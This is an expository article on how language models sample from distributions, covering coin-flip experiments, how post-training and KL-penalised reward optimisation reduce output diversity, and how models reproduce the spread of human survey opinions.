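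Without any flips in the prompt, every model favored heads. When the prompt described the coin in words ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time"), the versions without instruction training still gave heads about 60–80%, whatever X was. The instruction-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100.

Example flips worked better than the description. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips brought it closer still, but a gap remained even after 100. Larger models did no better, and in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), the largest model was usually further from the target than the smaller ones.

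Gupta and colleagues compared these changes with Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. If the initial belief about the coin is equivalent to having seen a heads and b tails, and the prompt then shows h heads in n flips, the revised probability of heads is

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

Someone who starts with a = 7 and b = 3 and sees two heads in ten flips arrives at 9/20, or 45%. The revision is correct, but the result is still far from the observed 20% because the starting point was so biased towards heads. The researchers think that most of their models' errors come from a poor starting belief that is revised in roughly the right way.

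The fit is imperfect because recent flips counted for more than old ones. Gupta and colleagues modeled this by multiplying a and b by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip. With γ = 0.9, only about the last ten flips matter much. This forgetting doesn't by itself count against the Bayesian description, because the coin in this experiment switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and giving recent flips more weight is reasonable for anyone who suspects a switch. It would be a mistake for a coin whose bias never changes. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for a fair coin would keep fluctuating by about 11 percentage points around the true value, no matter how many flips it included.

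A newer experiment, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), gave less encouraging results. It showed seven instruction-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin flips, one per conversational turn, and had them predict the next flip each time. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. However, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models' predictions also depended on whether the flips arrived over many turns or all in one prompt.

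Samanta and colleagues treat the extreme probabilities as overconfidence about the coin. But the prompt's wording, "Predict the next flip", asks for a prediction rather than a simulation, so a model that had correctly estimated that the coin lands heads 75% of the time could still put nearly all its probability on heads. The experiment doesn't show whether the model misjudged the coin or judged it correctly and predicted the more likely side.

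Learning from flips in the prompt helps when they come from a real coin, but it can skew a batch, where the model learns from its own draws. Suppose a model starts with a = b = 1 and draws each flip with the probability that Bayes' rule gives, treating its earlier draws as evidence. An early run of heads makes further heads more likely, and nothing pulls the share back towards 50%. This process is called Pólya's urn, and its long-run share of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. To stay near its target, a model has to keep using the stated probabilities or favour outcomes that have been underrepresented in its recent draws.

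The batch results show signs of both tendencies. The jumps away from recent values and the missing repeats show the model avoiding its earlier draws. The repeating cycles look more like imitation, because once the same ten digits have appeared several times in the same order, the text is strong evidence for what comes next. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

### Describing the target instead of drawing from it

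A model can also state a distribution by writing down the probabilities. Jang and colleagues compared this with drawing, using ten prompts on GPT-4o. They used five targets: a whole number from 1 to 5 with equal probabilities, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. With eight of the prompts, they asked for one draw per call and made 200 calls for each target. With the other two, they asked for a list of example draws or for the probabilities in JSON, a standard data format.

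| Prompt | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Verbatim feedback | 0.47 |
| Apologetic framing | 0.48 |
| Third-person framing | 0.50 |
| Naming the model's bias | 0.52 |
| Example draws in the prompt | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| List of example draws | 0.03 |
| Written probabilities | 0.03 |

A model that always answered a given request with the same option, one with the highest probability, would average 0.54 on these targets. The single-draw prompts therefore did only a little better than no variation at all. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 over 200 draws, so the list and the written probabilities were as close to the targets as could be expected.

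Example draws in the prompt barely helped GPT-4o, although they clearly affected the small models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the small models were continuing a text about coin flips, where the next word should follow the pattern, while GPT-4o was answering a request. This is only a guess, because the models and the targets also differed.

Jang and colleagues classify the list as a description, but it is also a short batch of draws. A list with seven As and three Bs describes a 70/30 target well in any order. The list's low TV distance shows that GPT-4o can match the target proportions, which is a much weaker ability than drawing at random.

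Arabi and colleagues ran similar tests on a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with different results. They first asked it to name a distribution from a description and give its parameters. In one prompt, they described repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551 and asked which distribution the number of trials up to the first success follows. The right answer is a geometric distribution with p = 0.551. For five of six distribution families, the model gave the right answer for 90% to 100% of the targets.

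Its draws from those five families were poor, with median excess TV ranging from 0.37 to 0.82. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The researchers also calculated the model's probabilities exactly for 27 targets with few outcomes and found a median TV distance of 0.37, so the error is already in the probabilities before any draw.

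So far this agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that the model can identify a distribution but can't sample from it. The results differ when the model has to write out the probabilities. Arabi and colleagues asked for five outcomes with their probabilities, on 100 targets from five families. With one list per target, they could read at most 45% of the lists, and only 5% with some prompts. One version of the prompt produced lists of all-zero probabilities for 46 of the targets. Even the readable lists had a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target. Arabi and colleagues conclude that the written probabilities were as wrong as the draws.

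### Why the two results differ

Model size is one possible explanation. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-4o, but it is surely much larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Arabi and colleagues limit their finding to the small model. They note that the researchers who proposed this kind of prompt used commercial models and open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and saw larger gains in larger models. Size did not help with direct draws. On the same 100 targets, four untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had a median excess TV of 0.63 to 0.72, slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.59. If writing improves with size and drawing doesn't, the gap should be widest in large models, but neither experiment measured both across a wide range of sizes.

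The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. For a 70/30 choice, the correct list is 0.7 and 0.3. One of Arabi and colleagues' targets is the highest of three four-sided dice. The prompt gives the formula, but the model still has to calculate that the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64. The prompt also asks for five outcomes, although this target has only four. For a target spread evenly over ten outcomes, even the best list of five would have a TV distance of 0.5. Some of the 0.71 therefore comes from the format and some from arithmetic, and a small model is likely to do badly on both.

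A third explanation is that the model copies from the prompt. Jang and colleagues put the target distribution in the prompt, so when it was uneven, GPT-4o could describe it perfectly by repeating the numbers. When the probabilities were equal, it only had to divide 1 by the number of options. The naming test in Arabi and colleagues' study also allows partial copying. In the geometric example, the question includes the value 0.551, and the model has to supply only the name. Their probability lists mostly required calculation, and the model did badly on them.

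These three explanations are compatible, and the published comparisons don't separate them. The naming test and the probability lists share only one family of targets, the hypergeometric. A more informative test would give models of several sizes the same targets, some with the probabilities printed in the prompt and some with only a description from which to calculate them. Each model would name the distribution, write out its probabilities and draw from it.

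### Does the model know the distribution?

Jang and colleagues call the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it the "KNOWS/DOES split". They think GPT-4o has the knowledge it needs and fails only when it has to produce one draw at a time. They accept that describing is easier, but regard this difference as the point of the comparison rather than a flaw in it.

People who know that coin flips are independent still alternate too often when they make up a sequence. Similarly, when Gemini reasoned about its previous draw, it stated the rule of independence correctly and then gave an answer that fit its usual pattern. Someone who tested only the model's explanations would have overestimated its ability to sample.

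Repeating a stated 70/30 is weak evidence that a model knows anything about chance, because a program that only copied numbers from the prompt would score perfectly on the same test. GPT-4o does more than copy, since its single draws follow whichever option has the larger number. But that doesn't show that the model connects "0.7" with how often it should give an answer over many calls.

A simpler possible explanation of the gap is that the model always gives its single best response, not that it fails to use what it knows. A description has one correct form, so such a model can describe a distribution perfectly, but it will repeat the same answer when asked for draws. This fits GPT-4o, whose draws were almost constant. It fits the small Qwen model less well, because giving 67.8% to a side with a 0.5% chance isn't choosing the best answer either.

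Tests in which the prompt doesn't give the target distribution are better evidence of knowledge, because the model can't copy the answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered survey questions. The distributions it wrote had an average TV distance of 0.22 from the real ones, compared with 0.46 for answers collected from simulated respondents.

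## What post-training does to the probabilities

Almost every model in the experiments so far had been post-trained. Developers of many open models also publish the base model, so researchers can give both versions the same task and see what changed. The base model usually comes closer to the target, though it is rarely a good sampler either.

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, one per call, until they had 1,500 valid answers from it. They used the Llama 3.1 models from their test of short sequences, which included a base model and four post-trained versions in each size. Three of these versions followed recipes from Tulu, an open post-training project. One used supervised fine-tuning, and another used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. The third used the full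 Tulu recipe, which combines both methods and adds reinforcement learning. The fourth version was Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

Measured by chi-square, the four post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. Llama-Instruct was the farthest, answering 7 most of the time, and the version with supervised fine-tuning was the closest. The base model's most frequent answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

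Raising the temperature to add entropy doesn't undo the change. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each post-trained version's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The post-trained versions' answers were still further from uniform than the base model's, because much of the added entropy came from tokens that aren't valid answers.

Gu and colleagues read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 directly, with reasoning turned off. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, every digit had between 5% and 14%. In the post-trained version, two digits together had 97%. The total variation distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution rose from 0.12 to 0.77. For OLMo-3-7B, it rose from 0.11 in the base model to 0.65 in the reasoning version.

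The largest set of pairs comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which compares 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on number ranges as large as 1 to 100. The tuned version was less uniform in all 15 pairs. Gemma 3 4B had one of the biggest changes, with its TV distance from uniform on numbers from 1 to 30 rising from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a maximum of 0.967. When the reply already began with "Answer:", its tuned version put practically all its probability on 17. Across the pairs, the base models gave the two ends of the range 30% to 60% as much probability as an average number in between, while the tuned models gave them almost none.

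All of these targets were uniform. Jang and colleagues also included uneven ones, and drew 200 answers for each of five targets from three pairs of models. These are the TV distances:

| Model family | Average, base | Average, instruct | 70/30 choice, base | 70/30 choice, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

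A perfect sampler would have an average distance of about 0.04. The instruct version of Qwen2.5 is as far from each of the five targets as a model that always gives a single most likely option. Preference tuning can't be the whole cause, because Mistral's average distance more than doubled after post-training that its developer describes as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

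Llama is an exception on the 70/30 choice, where its instruct version did as well as a perfect sampler would with 200 draws. The same model missed the fair coin's 50/50 split by 0.41, giving one side in about nine flips out of ten. The good result may be luck, because a habitual preference for one option does little harm when the target is skewed in a similar way.

All three base models also did poorly on the two uneven five-option targets, with distances of 0.30 to 0.37 from each. Instruction tuning raised the average distance of Llama's separate draws from 0.19 to 0.34, but when Llama wrote a list of 20 example draws in one response, tuning slightly reduced the average distance, from 0.08 to 0.06. The tuned model evidently still had the information about the target.

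Larger models aren't reliably better at sampling. In West and Potts' single-number test, every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) set 448 sampling problems and counted a problem as passed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject 100 separate draws at a lenient threshold of 0.0001. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters passed 17.7% of the problems, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. These models differ in much more than size, so we can't tell from this comparison why the small one did better.

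### Stage by stage

The developers of OLMo-2 publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Jang and colleagues ran their five targets on all of them:

| OLMo-2 7B | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. These increases don't measure how harmful each method is on its own. DPO was applied only to a model that supervised fine-tuning had already changed, and reinforcement learning came last, when the average was already within 0.13 of what a constant answer would score.

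Jang and colleagues found that a long period of ordinary next-token training didn't have the same effect. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as Qwen2.5's instruct version and adds trillions of tokens that aren't instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruct version scored 0.540.

The comparison between base and instruct versions is weakened because the two received different prompts. Base models often don't follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first, while the instruct models got only the request. Example draws can help a small model, so the prompts might account for some of the gap.

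A further experiment kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If θ₀ is the set of base weights and θ₁ the set after tuning, the difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the whole effect of tuning on the network. The researchers built models with weights

θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

for several values of α. At α = 0 this is the base model, at 1 the tuned model, and at 1.25 a model pushed a quarter further in the same direction. For OLMo-2 they used the update from supervised fine-tuning, and for Qwen2.5 the whole change from base to instruct. The table also gives the probability of each model's favorite answer, averaged over the five targets.

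| α | OLMo-2, TV | OLMo-2, favorite | Qwen2.5, TV | Qwen2.5, favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 40% | 0.248 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 46% | 0.379 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

The error grows with the size of the update in both families, apart from a tiny dip at the start for OLMo-2. With the same three-example prompt, Qwen2.5's instruct version scores 0.459 instead of 0.540. Prompt format therefore explains a little under a quarter of the original gap, and the weights explain the rest. The value at 1.25 is harder to interpret because pushing weights beyond what training produced could also damage a model in other ways.

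Qwen2.5 fits the description of a model that puts too much probability on one option much better than OLMo-2 does. In the five targets, the most likely option has an average probability of 46%. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2 gives its top option an average of 48%, which is about right, but its TV distance is still 0.317. It must be favoring the wrong options, or be too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others.

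Which stage narrows the output most also depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of the newer Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 responses to each prompt, on 15 tasks ranging from summarizing to mathematics, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. This measures variety without comparing the responses to a target distribution.

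| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. For Think, the reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning used 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, and most of the diversity disappeared at once. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources. This restored some of the diversity, so DPO had more left to remove. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of the diversity.

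Part of the lost diversity was variety in wrong answers, which has no value. To exclude it, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38% did. They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which brought back almost no diversity on any task. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights and doesn't come from reasoning before answering.

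### One answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to give the example answers a high probability. More exactly, it minimizes the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to each example answer. Suppose a prompt occurs 100 times in the data, 70 times with answer A and 30 times with B. If q is the probability of A, the average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

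and it is lowest at q = 0.7. Nothing in this method prefers a single answer. But fine-tuning data often contain just one answer per prompt, and if a prompt occurs only with "heads", the loss is lowest when the model always says "heads".

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, work out what limited data do to variety. They measure it by the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws are the same:

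C(p) = Σ p(x)².

It is 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a model that never varies. Now imagine fine-tuning many copies of a model on separate samples from the target p. If q is the distribution that a copy learns, and b is the average of q − p over the copies, then the expected collision probability is

E[C(q)] = C(p) + V + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x)b(x),

where V is the sum of the variances of the learned probabilities.

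Suppose each copy is trained on one flip of a fair coin and learns to repeat the result. Half of the copies always output heads and half always output tails. The probabilities averaged over the copies are exactly right, so b is zero. But each of the two probabilities has a variance of 0.25, so V is 0.5 and the expected collision probability is 1. Every copy has collapsed, although neither the method nor the data is biased. If each copy were trained on 100 flips and learned their frequencies, V would be only 0.005.

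The last term of the equation can be negative, in which case a model may vary too much. Skobelev and colleagues found this when they compared four instruction-tuned models with human programmers. They measured similarity between programs instead of exact collisions. The models' median ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one post-trained model wrote more varied programs than people did.

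They also prove that the gap in collision probability between model and target can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, which here is the difference between the model's average loss on the target and the lowest achievable loss. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads 70% of the time, the gap is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, and the bound is about 0.30. The bound is loose, but it falls to zero as the model's loss approaches the minimum, so supervised fine-tuning on enough data from the right distribution has to produce the right amount of variety.

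That condition fails when the answers come from a biased source. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's Instruct line include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If a teacher model usually gives 42 when asked for a random number, a student that learns the teacher's distribution perfectly will do the same. Answers written by people could pass on human biases in the same way. Either would help explain how a model like Mistral can lose accuracy without preference tuning, although Jang and colleagues did not examine its training data.

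### Rewards and the pull back to the starting model

Preference tuning with a reward model, and reinforcement learning generally, work from scores instead of example answers. The model writes responses, each response y receives a reward R(y), and training raises the probability of responses that score well. The average reward of a model with probabilities π(y) is

Σ π(y)R(y).

A model's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, so it can never exceed the reward of the best single response. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring response brings the average below that maximum. Jang and colleagues likewise point out that repeating one best answer is optimal when answers are rewarded individually. If a grader gives full marks to both "heads" and "tails", every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so the model has no incentive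 to simulate a fair coin rather than always answer "heads".

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly so that the text stays fluent. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, and the quantity to maximize becomes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for all responses, and solving for π gives

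π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has no separate reward model, but Skobelev and colleagues note that it fits a model of this same form. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the initial belief and the reward as evidence, which is how *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets it.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

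π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

If two answers are equally likely in the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.05 makes the odds exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so a 50/50 split becomes 88/12. The small difference in reward has a large effect because the formula divides it by β before taking the exponential.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. If the starting model outputs heads 60% of the time, and heads and tails earn the same reward, the optimum among those two answers is still 60/40. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress this case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* because it is standard in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Such training can't reduce the starting model's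 preference for common correct solutions over unusual ones, though by this formula it doesn't increase it either.

A reward model trained on human choices will rarely give two answers exactly equal rewards. These models usually assume the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the odds that a rater prefers A to B are exp(R(A) − R(B)). If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the optimum with β = 1 gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so B almost never appears even though 30% of raters preferred it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case of this bias preference collapse.

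### Must the penalty fail to prevent collapse?

Theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer a probability above zero, the optimal model does too, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under common settings the optimal model concentrates its probability on one kind of response, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training.

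Both results follow from the same formula, and the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every answer keeps some probability, but that probability can be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 reward gap with a β of 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The odds against the less rewarded answer are then exp(100), or roughly 10⁴³ to 1, so in practice no user will ever see it.

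Some researchers have tried the penalty the other way round, as Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)), which is called forward KL. It becomes very large when the new model almost never gives an answer that the starting model gives often. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum as

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The following table applies both formulas to two answers that start at 50/50 and have a reward gap of 0.1. It shows the share left for the answer with the lower reward.

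| β | Usual KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |

The forward penalty has a much milder effect at low β, but neither version is designed to produce a 50/50 split. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength and the sizes of the rewards. A strong enough penalty can keep several good answers likely, but it keeps bad ones likely too. The formula also implies that a suitable reward bonus for the rarer answer could make the two equally likely, and some proposed fixes to the objective rely on this.

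*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. In its account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse that this objective creates, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper rejects the common view that too little exploration or a weak penalty fully explains the problem.

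These results describe the best possible solution or an idealized course of training, and real training stops earlier. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think line had no KL penalty, yet Karouzos and colleagues found slightly more diversity after it than before. The Instruct line had the same kind of stage, and its diversity fell by 5 points on average. On grade-school mathematics, though, that stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, which fits the expectation that a checkable reward concentrates probability on the dominant correct method. A reward's effect on diversity evidently depends on the task and on how narrow the model's outputs already are.

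### Do raters prefer typical text?

The formulas leave a question about requests like a coin flip or a joke, where many answers are equally good. If their rewards were really equal, the starting ratios would survive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards aren't equal because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They write the reward as

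R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise,

where R_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The base model's log probability serves as the measure of typicality, since a base model learns what text usually looks like. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out. This leaves the base distribution raised to a power γ above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If two such answers start at 60/40 and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the split becomes 69/31. If α is nine times β, γ is 10 and the split is 98/2. The preference for typical text therefore acts as a tiebreaker, and its effect is stronger when the penalty is weaker.

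The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt and have the same correctness rating, and finds that the more typical response tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another base model, GLM 4.5.

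West and Potts found some evidence for the same conclusion in a smaller study. They collected 720 comparisons of short poems by a base model and two post-trained versions. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but people's preferences correlated with how pleasant a poem was (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with how original it was (−0.08).

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A more typical response may also be clearer or better organized, so raters who call it more helpful could be right. In that case, part of the estimated α belongs in R_true. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so one can't calculate how much a given model should narrow just by inserting 0.57. Finally, the rated responses answered ordinary requests, and raters may have no strong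 opinion about a single "7" given in reply to a request for a random number.

Raising a distribution to a power keeps its options in the same order, so if post-training only sharpens the distribution, the base model's favorite among equally good answers should remain the favorite. This holds in West and Potts' result, where 7 was the favorite both before and after post-training, but not in Gu and colleagues' measurements of OLMo-3-7B. The base version gives the digit 4 a probability of 13.6% and 3 a probability of 13.2%, so sharpening alone would leave 4 slightly ahead of 3. In the reasoning version, 3 has 69% and 4 has 4%, behind both 7 and 5.

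## Reproducing the spread of human opinion

To match the spread of human answers to a survey question, a model has to get the share of people who choose each answer from the prompt or infer it from its training data. The question's wording doesn't specify these shares, whereas the word "fair" specifies the probabilities of a coin flip. The shares also differ between groups and change over time, and researchers know them only through surveys, which have errors.

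Sampling error is often the smallest of these errors. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models with the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each country. If a population is evenly divided among four answers, the expected TV distance between it and a random sample of 1,000 people is only about 0.02. Other errors are harder to estimate. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) mentions unrepresentative samples, question wording, respondents' wish to give acceptable answers, and opinions that change after the survey. A model whose answers differ from an old poll may be closer to current opinion.

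The right response also depends on what the user asks for. A user who asks "What do you think of the death penalty?" wants the model to answer for itself, and survey results are a target for that answer only if someone decides that the model should resemble the people surveyed. A user who writes "Answer as a 45-year-old Republican with a college degree" wants the reply of one simulated person. Many people fit that description and they disagree, so no single reply is correct, and over many calls the model's replies should vary as much as theirs do. A user who asks "How do Republicans divide on the death penalty?" wants an estimate, and the one correct answer is a list of percentages.

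### Should a model mirror the public?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points out that every reply to a subjective question, even a refusal, conveys an opinion and can influence the user's beliefs. If a chatbot gives millions of users the same view, that view may gain far more influence than the number of people who hold it would suggest. Answers drawn from the public's distribution would at least present each view in proportion to how many people hold it. A similar argument applies outside politics. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a model whose book reviews are overwhelmingly positive, and suggests matching them to the range of reviews that readers write.

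One objection is that nobody can say which public the model should match. Santurkar and colleagues note that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that closely matching some groups would mean reproducing racist views. They intend their measurements for finding failures and warn developers against optimizing for them indiscriminately. Liu and colleagues propose matching the average opinion across countries, because a model can't match every country at once. But the average depends on whether each country or each person counts equally, and it may not match the opinions of any country.

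Mirroring would also serve individual users badly, because each of them sees only one draw. If the public were split 60/40 on the death penalty, the model might support it in one conversation and oppose it in the next for no reason. Where opinion depends on facts, the model would repeat mistakes as often as the public makes them. Describing how people divide, and why, seems a better default for conversation than giving a random opinion, because every user gets the whole range of views in one reply.

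These objections are much weaker when a user asks for a simulation, for instance to test a questionnaire before sending it to real people. The user has then chosen the population, and the remaining question is whether the model reproduces its opinions accurately. Santurkar and colleagues still warn that models that can imitate any group on request could reinforce echo chambers and polarization.

### Reading opinions from the next token

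To measure models' opinions, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The polls also recorded respondents' characteristics, so the dataset has separate answer distributions for 60 US demographic groups. Answers are weighted to correct for groups the sample over- or underrepresents.

The researchers gave a model the question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter being the next token. They then rescaled only the letter probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if A has a probability of 0.42, B has 0.14 and the other options have 0, the result is 75% for A and 25% for B. They handled refusals separately. This method takes only one call per question, but it requires access to the probabilities and can't capture an answer that a model reaches by reasoning first.

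Many survey answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the options and use the Wasserstein-1 distance W, which takes the order into account. With N options, the greatest possible distance is N − 1, so their alignment score for one question is

1 − W / (N − 1),

which they average over all questions. A perfect match scores 1.

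"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with US opinion surveys. On most topics, the models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback widened the gap and moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

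Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, takes its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. They also read the probability the model assigned to each option, and found that it was concentrated on a few answers while people's answers were more varied.

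Concentrated distributions usually score poorly on such comparisons, even when the model's most likely answer is also the most common human answer. Suppose people divide 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options. A model that always gives the most common answer has a TV distance of 0.6 and an alignment score of 0.67. A model that gives each option 25%, which takes no knowledge of human opinion, does better on both measures, with a distance of 0.2 and a score of 0.83. An improved score may therefore mean only that the distribution has become flatter, so it should be compared with the score of a uniform guess.

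### Three methods on the same questions

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) included that comparison. It tested five models on 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries strongly disagree, and a new dataset in which 346 Americans rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. Some prompts only named the group, while others also gave its real answer distributions for five similar questions.

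The researchers obtained each distribution in three ways: by reading the option probabilities, by asking the model for 30 simulated answers in one response, and by asking it to state the percentages. The table gives TV distances averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Option probabilities | 30 answers in one response | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
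| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | not measured | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | not measured | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363. All three models' option probabilities scored worse than this, and every stated distribution scored better. GPT-4's stated distributions clearly contained information about the groups. Crowd workers who estimated the distributions for the two US datasets had an average distance of about 0.25. The best models were therefore roughly as good as people at this task, although the two averages cover different questions.

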